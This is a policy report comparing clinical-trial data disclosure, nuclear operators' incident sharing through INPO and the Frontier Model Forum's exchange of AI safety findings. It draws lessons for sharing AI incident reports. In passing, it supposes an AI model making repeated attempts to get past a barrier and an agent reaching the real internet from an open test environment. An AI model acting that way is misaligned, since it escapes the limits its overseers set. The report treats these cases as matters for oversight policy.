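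Health Canada was already planning to publish clinical information routinely when Doshi won. The new rules, set out in Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations (Public Release of Clinical Information)* (2019), took effect in March 2019. Clinical information in an application stops being confidential once the department has made its final decision. The exceptions are information the company did not use to support the drug's proposed use and descriptions of tests or methods that only the company uses.

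Health Canada's review works much as the EMA's does. The company proposes redactions and gives its reasons, and the department accepts or rejects them. Health Canada aims to post the documents within 120 days of starting the process, according to Emergo by UL's *Health Canada expands public access*.

### Definitions, proof and the cost of review

Canada's rules settle much of the dispute over redaction in advance. Under the EMA's general definition, a company can argue that almost any passage has commercial value, and the agency must answer each claim. The Canadian exceptions are narrower and easier to check. An AI law could similarly say that descriptions of failures are never confidential but training methods can be. The law would need regular updates because information can lose its commercial value, which is why the EMA reassesses redactions when a company submits the same report again.

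The burden of proof matters at least as much as the definition. A company knows its own business better than a regulator does, so it can best explain how disclosure would hurt it. If confidentiality had been presumed, the 216 passages that companies failed to justify properly would probably have stayed secret.

This rule only partly applies to AI. A company has every reason to object when a trial report reveals a manufacturing secret, because the company bears the loss. But if a test of an AI model reveals how to make a weapon, the risk falls on the public, and the developer may not object. An authority would have to check for such dangers itself, whatever the company says.

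Review was a lot of work for the EMA even when companies cooperated. In the first year, it lacked the staff to meet its target of publishing within 60 days of a drug's approval. Companies' mistakes added to the work. The agency sent back 14 of the 54 initial packages, and 19 of the final ones were unfit to publish.

EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, suggested that the EMA review commercial redactions only when somebody requests a document. This would save work on reports that nobody reads, but companies' unjustified redactions would stand until a reader challenged them. The EMA and Health Canada are piloting a way to save work while still reviewing redactions. One agency reviews the reports on a drug, and both publish them.

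A 120-day process would be too slow for an urgent warning about an AI system. Developers could skip it when sharing a short summary of what they learned, but full incident reports and test records would need a review closer to the EMA's. A legislature that required developers to release those documents would have to pay for the reviewers.

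## What outsiders found in released trial data

Independent researchers have used released trial data to question the safety or benefits of a diabetes drug, an influenza drug and an antidepressant. Short summaries were enough to raise concerns about the diabetes drug, but researchers needed fuller records for the other two findings. Some warnings did not hold up, and researchers have made mistakes with the data. Rival companies also use released results to decide which of their own projects to drop or delay. There is some evidence that this has slowed drug development.

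### Rosiglitazone and the first company register

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), a British drug company, began publishing its trial results because of a lawsuit over paroxetine, an antidepressant. *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register* (Dyer, 2004) reports that Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, accused the company of suppressing data from at least four paroxetine trials. GSK settled in August 2004. According to CBS News, it paid $2.5 million and became the first major drug maker to agree to disclose all its studies.

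Although the lawsuit concerned one drug, the settlement covered all of GSK's drugs. GSK had to keep an online trial register for ten years, with summaries that included side effects and early terminations, according to CMAJ (2004). Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure* reports that the register also had to include trials completed before December 2000 if they were likely to matter to a doctor's judgement. The first results due to go online came from 65 trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GSK sold as Avandia, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*.

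Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski used the register for a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many trials), published in May 2007. According to touchENDOCRINOLOGY's *The Blow Up*, they started with 116 trials and kept the 42 that lasted more than 24 weeks, had a randomised control group and reported both heart attacks and deaths from cardiovascular causes. Thirty-five of the 42 came from GSK's register.

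*Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the 42 trials had 27,847 patients. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone than on the alternatives, an odds ratio of 1.43. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, was 1.03 to 1.98. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the interval started just above 1, so the result was only just statistically significant. The odds ratio for cardiovascular death was higher, at 1.64, but it was not statistically significant because its interval, 0.98 to 2.74, included 1.

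*Thiazolidinediones*, a review of that class of drugs, reports that in July 2007 a panel of advisers to the FDA voted 20 to 3 that the evidence showed an increased risk to the heart from rosiglitazone. GSK had already run similar analyses in 2005 and 2006, with results in the same direction, according to a 2007 editorial reposted by SISA Lombardia, an Italian medical society. The register's main contribution was to let people outside the company run the same analyses and publish them.

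### Why the rosiglitazone result was fragile

Only about 0.6% of the patients in the 2007 analysis had a heart attack, and many trials had no heart attacks. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a similar set of 54 rosiglitazone trials that went to the FDA in 2010. No patient had a major cardiovascular event in 15 of them, and each of another 21 had events in only one treatment group.

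Zeros cause trouble in this kind of calculation. Suppose two of 100 patients on a drug have heart attacks and none of the 100 patients in the control group do. The odds ratio would be (2 × 100) ÷ (98 × 0), which has no value. Researchers often get round this by adding 0.5 to each of the four numbers:

(2.5 × 100.5) ÷ (98.5 × 0.5) = 5.1

Adding 0.1 instead would give a ratio of 21.4. A small trial like this one has little weight in the combined result, but the choice of method matters when there are dozens of them. When other researchers reanalysed Nissen and Wolski's data with different corrections, the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant.

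Sonal Singh and Yoon Loke, who had published their own analysis of long-term rosiglitazone trials, disagreed that this undermined the warning. They responded in *Rosiglitazone* to one such reanalysis, by Friedrich, pointing out that the estimated risk stayed much the same whatever the method. Both sides had a point, since the best estimate can stay the same while the uncertainty around it grows.

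A large trial designed to measure heart risk did not settle the matter. The European regulator had asked for one in 2000, and GSK reported the results of its RECORD trial in 2009. The trial compared patients taking rosiglitazone plus an older diabetes drug with patients taking two older drugs. *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease* reports that, among the trial's 4,447 patients, rosiglitazone increased heart failure but not overall cardiovascular illness or death, and that the data on heart attacks were inconclusive.

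In 2010 Europe nonetheless took rosiglitazone off the market, and the FDA announced tight restrictions. The FDA then asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to recheck the RECORD data, and Duke confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. In November 2013 the agency announced that it was removing some of the restrictions, citing "new information" on cardiovascular risk (FDA, 2013). The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) reports that the FDA said the RECORD data did not confirm the 2007 signal. Two years later the agency ended the drug's remaining special safety programme.

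### What the patient records added

GSK later began sharing individual patient records with outside researchers. Joshua Wallach and his colleagues obtained the records from 33 rosiglitazone trials with 21,156 patients and looked for heart attacks, heart failure and deaths from any cause. They published the results in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020).

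| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four outcomes | 1.33 | 1.09 to 1.61 |
| Heart failure | 1.54 | 1.14 to 2.09 |
| Heart attack | 1.17 | 0.92 to 1.51 |
| Cardiovascular death | 1.15 | 0.55 to 2.41 |
| Other death | 1.18 | 0.60 to 2.30 |

The records therefore supported a warning about heart failure, which RECORD had also found. They left the original question about heart attacks open.

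The 33% overall increase does not show up in the simple totals. Of the 11,837 patients on rosiglitazone, 274 (2.3%) had one of the events, compared with 219 of the 9,319 other patients (2.4%). The increase appears only when researchers compare patients within each trial and then combine the comparisons. This is the right approach because some trials enrolled much sicker patients than others.

Patient records also exposed errors in GSK's summaries. Earlier analyses had used the summaries for 29 of the trials, and in 26 of these the patient records listed more heart attacks than the summaries did. In five trials the patient records listed fewer cardiovascular deaths.

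After a reader questioned its figures, Wallach's team found that it had undercounted deaths in four trials. In *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data*, Wallach, Krumholz and Ross (2021) suspect that GSK's file of deaths for one large trial was incomplete, possibly because of the steps taken to anonymise it. The other three trials came with no such file, so the team had to search for deaths in general lists of side effects, which used inconsistent labels.

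The researchers could not rerun their analysis to check. They had worked on a secure server from which they could not download data, their access had expired at about the time they submitted the article, and GSK had moved its data to another platform. They still believe their main conclusions are correct, and suggest that researchers should keep access for perhaps five years after publication. A law that gave outsiders access to AI incident logs would need a similar provision so that their findings could be checked if somebody disputed them.

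### Tamiflu and the full study reports

Researchers at Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, decided that summaries and journal articles were not good enough for assessing Tamiflu, an influenza drug that many governments had stockpiled. An earlier Cochrane review had concluded that Tamiflu prevented complications. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that this conclusion relied on a company-funded analysis of ten trials, eight of which had never been published in full.

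Peter Doshi, the researcher who later sued Health Canada, and the rest of the Cochrane team tried to get the clinical study reports instead. They got some from the EMA, but Roche, the manufacturer, did not release its full reports until 2013.

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. It caused nausea and vomiting in some patients, and there was no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

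The reports mattered most for pneumonia, one of the complications that governments hoped to prevent. Patients on Tamiflu had fewer cases, but most cases were unverified. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the difference was not statistically significant. A summary that gave only the number of cases in each group would have hidden this, because it would not have shown how doctors diagnosed pneumonia. An AI model's refusal rate likewise depends on what the testers counted as a refusal.

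The reports showed that the evidence for a major public purchase of Tamiflu was much weaker than the published articles had suggested. The review did not prove that the drug is useless against severe influenza. Few people in the trials went to hospital, so the trials could easily have missed a modest benefit, and specialists still disagree about how much Tamiflu helps the sickest patients.

### Study 329 and the patient forms

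The third case also involves paroxetine, the drug in Spitzer's lawsuit. Study 329 tested it on 275 adolescents with depression, and a 2001 journal article presented it as safe and effective. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, court documents later showed that a medical communications company had ghostwritten the article and that the trial had failed to show either efficacy or safety. The manufacturer, which later became part of GSK, had sent the article to doctors who were prescribing the drug to adolescents.

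In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and her colleagues published a reanalysis of a paroxetine trial, as part of an initiative in which outsiders republish trials that the original researchers abandoned or misreported. They had access to case report forms, on which a trial's doctors record what happens to each patient, for 34% of the participants. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that the original researchers had filed some events under mild headings such as "mood lability", and that Le Noury's team reclassified them as suicidal behaviour or thoughts. The team concluded that the trial had shown paroxetine to be neither safe nor effective for these patients.

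The researchers needed the original descriptions to find this, because the problem was in the labels the company used to compile its summaries. Even a table of patient records would have repeated those labels.

Reclassification involves judgement, and a team that expects to find harm may see it in an ambiguous note. Le Noury's team also examined the forms for only about a third of the patients. But its conclusion about efficacy agrees with *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents*, which reports a pooled estimate for paroxetine that shows no clear benefit over placebo.

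Reports of publicly funded trials need checking, as company reports do. One such trial, the American STAR\*D, is the most influential study of what to do when a first antidepressant fails. *Restoring STAR\*D* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the trial's main publications departed from the planned analysis, and that earlier reanalyses had found lower remission rates than those publications reported.

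An AI developer could mislabel an incident in the same way, even in good faith. Its report might describe "unexpected use of a tool" when the model's log shows repeated attempts to get past a barrier. A clearinghouse that received only the report would pass the wrong lesson on to other developers. It would need the power to request the full log of any incident, though it would not need the logs of all of them.

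### False alarms and missed harms

The 2007 warning about rosiglitazone and heart attacks may have been a false alarm. It contributed to restrictions on the drug, whose annual sales had peaked at around $3.3 billion. When the FDA began to lift the restrictions, most people considered the decision moot, according to AJMC, an American medical journal. Patients probably lost less than GSK, the drug's maker, because they could take other diabetes drugs.

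The warning also meant that manufacturers of new diabetes drugs had to run large, expensive trials to show that their products did not cause heart attacks or strokes. In 2015, according to AJMC, one of these trials unexpectedly found that a new class of drugs improved heart failure. Without the rosiglitazone dispute, companies might have taken much longer to discover this.

The misleading account of Study 329 did more lasting damage than the rosiglitazone warning. It stood in the medical literature for 14 years before the reanalysis appeared, while the FDA took about six years to act on doubts about the warning. Outsiders' mistakes are easier to correct because other people can get the same data, but when a company makes a mistake with data that only it holds, nobody else can notice.

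On balance, these cases favour release, although they are not a fair sample. They are famous because researchers found something, and nobody keeps a list of the reanalyses that found nothing or were wrong.

The cases are a limited guide for AI policymakers for two reasons. First, independent researchers, not competing companies, made all three findings. A law that required AI developers to share data only with one another would exclude such researchers. Second, the findings took years. Nissen and Wolski published almost three years after the settlement, and the Tamiflu review took about five years from Hayashi's complaint. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a similar review of an AI model might arrive after most users had switched to a newer one, though its lessons could still apply to later models.

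### How often researchers use the data

Demand for patient-level data has been modest. BioLINCC, an archive supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, holds data from about 100 trials. It received 370 requests between 2000 and 2016, a little over 20 a year, according to *Data sharing in clinical trials*. Thirty per cent of the requests led to at least one publication.

Companies have made many more trials available than that. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), the platform Wallach's team used, held more than 3,000 trials from 13 sponsors in 2017, according to *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data* (So and Knoppers, 2017). Vivli, which opened in July 2018, has since become the world's largest repository of clinical trials, according to *Health Data Sharing Platforms*. Researchers can download some of Vivli's data but can use the rest only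 on a secure server.

Use is low partly because some of the trials researchers want are unavailable. The YODA Project at Yale University handles requests for Johnson & Johnson's data. By August 2018, researchers had asked it about more than 200 unlisted trials, and the company could make 124 of them available, according to *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*. The rest were mostly early trials in healthy volunteers, trials still running or only recently ended, and trials of products that regulators had not yet approved. Researchers may therefore be least able to get data when a product is new and a warning would be most useful.

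The number of requests is a poor measure of value, since a single analysis of GSK's register changed how regulators test diabetes drugs. Sharing can be cheap once a system exists. The US National Cancer Institute spent about $130,000 to open its data platform to additional studies and about $17,000 to add the first one. These sums don't include the cost of reviewing documents for secrets.

### How competitors respond to one another's results

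Drug companies pay close attention to their rivals' failures. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed more than 10,000 drug projects that entered phase 2, the first major test of whether a drug works, between 1997 and 2014. He measured how often companies dropped a project soon after a rival abandoned a related one.

Companies' response to a rival's failure depended on how similar the two drugs were. If the rival's drug treated the same disease by the same biological mechanism, its failure more than doubled the rate at which companies ended their own projects. If it used the same mechanism against a different disease, the rate rose by 18%. If it treated the same disease by a different mechanism, there was no effect on average. In 2018, for example, a cancer drug made by Incyte failed, and NewLink Genetics and Bristol-Myers soon stopped trials of drugs with the same mechanism.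 Krieger estimates that learning from rivals' failures redirected more than $2 billion of research spending.

Frontier developers build their models in broadly similar ways, so they probably resemble the companies with the most to learn from one another. A flaw in one model's safeguards is a reason to check other models for the same flaw.

Krieger's companies often knew little more than that a rival had given up. The 2007 US reporting law gave companies details, and *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined how they used them. University researchers had already begun to disclose more in 2004, when leading medical journals made trial registration a condition of publication. The law should therefore have made the most difference for diseases in which companies ran most of the trials, so the study compared those diseases with the others.

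After the law, companies became about 5% more likely to suspend a project, and the increase was larger for the diseases where companies ran most trials. They also started fewer new projects. Serious harms to patients became less frequent, which suggests that companies had learned about safety as well as commercial prospects. Hsu and colleagues estimate that the two effects on public health are of similar size, but they rely on comparisons between very different diseases.

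A second study, *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025), looked at company trials before and after the Final Rule took effect in 2017 and found a clearer drawback.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Successful phase 2 trials reported within two years | 85% | 92% |
| Unsuccessful phase 2 trials reported within two years | 60% | 75% |
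| Median length of a phase 2 trial | about 700 days | about 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial within a year | almost 70% | under 50% |
| Active sites two years into a phase 2 cancer trial | about 8 | under 4 |

The rule led companies to disclose the results they had been most inclined to withhold. But they also slowed down, and the study argues that many were waiting to see what their rivals would report.

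An example with invented numbers shows why a company might wait for a rival's trial results. A trial costs 30 and has a 40% chance of producing a drug worth 100, so running it now is worth (0.4 × 100) − 30 = 10 on average. A rival is testing a drug so similar that either both will work or neither will, and the market has room for both. If the company waits a year for the rival's results, it will spend the 30 only if the rival succeeds, so waiting is worth 0.4 × (100 − 30) = 28, or about 25 after a 10% reduction for the delay. If the rival could keep its results secret, waiting would be worth only 9 (the original 10 less the same 10%), and the company would start at once. But the rival can reason in the same way, and neither company learns anything if both wait.

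The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Company trials slowed most when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. Universities and other non-commercial sponsors also began to report more promptly, yet their trials slowed much less or not at all. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that comparing trials before and after a rule can pick up other changes, such as rising costs. The slowdown remains when they leave out everything after March 2020, so the pandemic did not cause it.

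Companies may respond to their rivals' openness by disclosing less. Capkun, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Do firms respond to peer disclosures?*, found that companies were less likely to disclose trial results when more of their peers had disclosed results from closely related trials. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* found that a company became 13% less likely to report its trial results after a competitor's drug won approval. Both findings are bad news for any voluntary exchange that relies on goodwill.

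Sharing data would probably have weaker commercial effects for AI incidents than for drug trials. Rivals can use a trial result to judge whether a whole line of research is worth pursuing, while they would mostly use an incident report to avoid the same mistake. Evaluation results are closer to trial results, since they can reveal how capable a rival's next model is.

Delay would also have different effects in the two industries. When drug companies wait for one another, patients wait longer for treatments that work, whereas some people would welcome a slower release of powerful AI models. The main danger with AI is that a developer might put off its own safety tests in the hope of learning from another's, which is another reason to pair a duty to share with a duty to test.

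## How nuclear operators share incident reports with one another

Since shortly after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators have shared reports of failures and mistakes through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body they fund. No law requires them to join, but peer pressure, insurance and the regulator make it hard to stay out. INPO shares its reports with every operator but not with the public, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the government keep its copies secret. American reactors appear to have become much safer since 1979, although it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from sharing.

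### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio, lost the supply of water that carried heat away from its reactor's cooling system. Pressure rose until a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping. The operators then mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. The event started almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident did 18 months later, according to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an account by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day.

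The incident at Davis-Besse was a near miss. Devanney explains in *A Little Background* that the plant's reactor was nearly identical to the one at Three Mile Island, but was new and still working up to full power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel.

Several people saw the danger, but no usable warning reached other plants. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged the company to give operators clear instructions about emergency cooling, but it sent none. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised the same problem in January 1978, but the agency did not notify the utilities. An engineer at another utility sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar analysis that April. The company took nine months to reply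 and never told its customers about the concern.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The accident would probably have been minor if they had left the cooling on. Little radiation escaped, but early estimates put the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

Even a warning sent to Three Mile Island might not have reached the control room. Analysts with no nuclear background sorted the reports from other plants, and some reports took months to reach the right person. The training department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. A duty to send warnings would have solved only part of the problem, because nobody made sure that the recipients used them.

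### How INPO handles an event

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to police its own standards and to analyse operating experience from every plant. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. According to *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's study of INPO's early years, they also hoped to avoid stricter regulation.

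Much of INPO's information comes from reports that utilities must file with the NRC about events such as reactor shutdowns and departures from a plant's technical specifications. The NRC makes these reports public. In INPO's early days, American plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, too many for each utility to study by itself.

INPO reviews incidents once for all operators, through its Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN). The *SEE-IN Program Description* describes how analysts screen the events, work out what action other plants might need to take, investigate some cases on site, send out the results and follow them up. They pass on only events that are significant and could happen elsewhere.

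GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, describes one case. In June 1989, poor drainage caused an electrical fault at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. A maintenance crew trying to clear it put a cable in the wrong place. The plant lost two of the pumps that circulate water through the reactor, and the operators shut it down. On 27 September, INPO sent the industry a report that traced the event to a lack of preventive maintenance. NRC staff decided in December that the industry needed a warning, but dropped their draft when they learned of INPO's report.

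INPO was quicker than the regulator, but it still took about three or four months. That may be acceptable for equipment that stays in service for decades, but it would be slow for AI models.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which runs a similar international system, uses two kinds of report, according to WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*. A Significant Event Report is advisory, and members decide which lessons apply to them. A Significant Operating Experience Report contains recommendations that members are expected to follow, and visiting reviewers check whether they did. American utilities also had a legal reason to pay attention, since the NRC required each one to have its own procedures for learning from operating experience.

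### Why it is hard to leave

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority over its members and relies mainly on peer inspections. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined the system as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. Roughly a third of the team were permanent inspectors. The rest were on loan from the industry, and those who joined for a single inspection could not come from the utility under review.

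An inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. INPO posted any lesson of wider value on a private website without naming the plant. The plant had to document how it would fix the problems the inspectors found, and INPO watched poor performers more closely.

INPO also graded every site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10–15% received a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

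The commission wrote that the meeting was not meant to shame anyone, but Rees's account describes the practice as "management by embarrassment", according to a summary by StoneTurn, a consultancy that reviewed safety at nuclear workplaces in 2011. Rees also recounts how INPO went over the heads of the managers at the Peach Bottom plant and got them replaced.

Insurance gives operators another reason to belong to INPO. INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers property damage and the cost of replacement power. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

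The NRC is less directly involved. From August 1990 it required its inspectors at each plant to read INPO's evaluations and check that the utility had reported any significant safety problem to the agency. The inspectors could not keep copies or use an evaluation as a basis for regulatory action, and INPO remained in charge of its own process.

### The court case over secrecy

INPO gave its event reports to the NRC on the condition that the agency not release them. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group linked to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing the Act's exemption for confidential commercial information, and the group sued.

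INPO threatened to stop volunteering the reports if they became public and to vigorously resist any attempt to compel them, according to the trial court in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990). The following year, an appeals panel asked for evidence on whether secrecy made people more candid, specifically testimony from ordinary plant employees about their willingness to speak to INPO's analysts.

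In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit vacated the panel's decision and, without that evidence, ruled seven to four for the NRC. The court held that commercial information a company volunteers to the government is confidential if the company would not customarily release it. The majority considered it common sense that breaking a confidence would discourage people from sharing more.

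The court kept an older and stricter test for information that the government compels companies to provide. Under it, information was confidential only if releasing it was likely to impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information or to cause the company substantial competitive harm. Critical Mass argued that the distinction would encourage agencies and companies to conspire to keep information from the public, because an agency could agree to accept voluntarily what it had the power to demand. The group alleged that the NRC had dropped plans for much wider compulsory reporting when INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority replied that the Act did not require agencies to use their powers in the way that made the most information public.

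Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in her dissent that a company could now make information confidential simply by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that no court would ask whether the custom was reasonable. She also noted that the NRC had conceded it could compel the reports. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1993, according to the Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993).

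The Supreme Court rejected the stricter test for compelled information in 2019 by six votes to three, according to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) predicted that the ruling would reduce public disclosure but might make companies more willing to give the government information. Requiring AI developers to report to a US agency would therefore not necessarily make their reports public. Congress would have to require publication if it wanted the openness that European drug regulators practise.

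### Candour and public scrutiny

INPO's officials gave GAO several reasons for keeping evaluations secret. The evaluations measure plants against standards of excellence that exceed the legal minimum, so a published list of shortcomings could make a safe plant look dangerous. They said that if evaluations were published, employees would also tell inspectors less, utilities would become defensive and aim only to meet the rules, and INPO would become another regulator.

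These arguments for confidentiality are stronger for evaluations than for event reports. An evaluation depends on frank interviews and on managers admitting weaknesses that have not yet caused trouble. The basic facts of a reportable event are already public through the utility's report to the NRC, so publishing INPO's account would mainly reveal its analysis. An AI law could similarly make the facts of serious incidents public while keeping near misses and peer criticism confidential.

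Secrecy also kept some safety information from the public. GAO found that over two years the NRC decided not to issue about 12 public notices because INPO had already warned the industry. The agency issued about 90 notices a year, so it withheld about 6% of those it might have issued (12 of 192). GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had done. The NRC also cut its special team inspections from 10 in 1981 to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work.

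Even people in the industry wanted more openness. In 1985 the Sillin Report, which utilities commissioned from their own leaders, recommended naming the plants that performed best and those that needed special attention. This was the only recommendation the industry rejected. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, called for publicly naming persistently poor performers and threatening them with the loss of their insurance.

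StoneTurn agreed that publication would increase INPO's influence but thought the utilities should release the findings themselves. Rees studied INPO without its cooperation. He obtained its documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so much of what outsiders know about the secret system became available through that law.

### Whether sharing made reactors safer

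Rees regarded self-regulation in the nuclear industry as a surprising success. The Deepwater Horizon commission was also impressed, but wrote only that the industry had "reportedly" achieved significant results.

The accident record suggests that reactors did become safer. The United States had accumulated a little over 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. No American power reactor had a comparable accident in the next three decades. If serious accidents had continued at a rate of one per 400 reactor-years, 100 reactors running for 20 years would have had 2,000 ÷ 400 = 5 accidents on average, and the chance of having none would have been e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%.

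But one accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate. If the true rate had always been one per 2,000 reactor-years, the chance of no accidents in 2,000 reactor-years would have been about 37%. The industry could therefore have had a clean record without becoming any safer.

Even if the improvement was real, it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to it. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The NRC introduced new requirements in the same period. INPO also trained staff and inspected plants, and either activity could have prevented more accidents than the event reports did.

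Davis-Besse continued to have serious problems. In 1979 the NRC identified a weakness in its backup water supply and recommended another pump. The utility still hadn't installed it when equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system in the mid-1980s. In 2002 the plant came close to disaster again because of damage to the top of its reactor vessel. StoneTurn reports that the NRC, GAO and the operator all concluded that the plant and the NRC could have prevented this by following established procedures. INPO had existed for more than 20 years by then, so even mature peer review can miss a dangerous problem or fail to get it fixed.

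### How AI developers differ from utilities

American utilities competed little with one another because most sold electricity in their own territories. A utility could report a faulty valve without helping a neighbour win its customers. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and staff, so an incident report could help a rival win them.

Utilities also had more to fear from one another's accidents. "We sink or swim together," one executive said in *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010). Devanney attributes this feeling partly to a federal liability law that in effect made utilities insure one another.

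This shared risk can change the earlier calculation, in which a company lost 5 by disclosing a flaw and gained only 2. Suppose the flaw gives each of its four rivals a 10% chance of an accident that would cost every company in the industry 10. If disclosure removes the danger, it saves the disclosing company 4 × 0.1 × 10 = 4 on average. The company then gains 2 + 4 − 5 = 1 overall, so it has a reason to disclose even if no law requires it. A serious AI accident could also bring strict regulation on every developer. But customers might switch from the company responsible to a competitor, in which case a rival's accident could benefit a developer.

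Nuclear lessons were also easier to transfer. If a valve sticks at one plant, engineers elsewhere can check whether they have the same valve. AI models built in similar ways can still behave differently, so a developer would often have to test its own model for a reported flaw.

INPO also worked alongside a regulator that licensed every plant and could fine its operator. A voluntary exchange among AI developers would lack that support unless governments created it. Sharing a report on a working jailbreak is also riskier than sharing one about a relief valve, which INPO could send to every member with little fear that a leak would help an attacker.

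## The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary exchange and US antitrust law

Since March 2025, six large American companies have exchanged safety findings through the Frontier Model Forum under a voluntary agreement. The Forum reports that members' safeguards have improved as a result, but it has published no figures, and the agreement is private. Members have avoided some discussions because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A Senate bill from July 2026 would exempt exchanges about the most serious AI risks from that law. Developers could then share with less legal risk, but they could still choose to share nothing. A legal duty to share would remove that choice and most of the antitrust risk, although rivals could learn a good deal about one another's plans.

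### What the six companies agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum started in July 2023 with a mandate to set up channels for sharing information about AI risks. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the Forum spent a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what they could exchange and what legal protection they needed. The Forum also tried out the idea on material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the agreement.

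The Frontier Model Forum's exchange covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks. The threats category includes information about attempts to break into or manipulate a model and who might be responsible. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon.

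The agreement has no separate category for incidents. A company could report an incident that revealed a flaw in a model or a worrying ability, as many incidents do. It is less clear that the agreement covers incidents caused mainly by a flaw in the test, such as when an AI agent reaches the real internet because engineers left a test environment open.

Recipients may use shared information only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, which include improving safeguards, detecting attacks, designing evaluations, planning for incidents and fixing their own vulnerabilities. This limit is harder to apply to some purposes than to others. Companies may use shared information in training, for example to generate artificial examples that close a known safety gap. Examples that teach a model to tell dangerous chemistry questions from innocent ones would make it safer,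 but they would also make it more pleasant to use and easier to sell.

The Forum has built legal and technical systems to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not explained how they work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a legal analysis that favours more cooperation, found very few public details about the mechanism.

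Many developers are outside the exchange. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, and neither is any startup or smaller company. The Chinese developers of the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) are not members either. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a warning that reaches only six companies leaves many users exposed.

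### What the Forum reports from the first year

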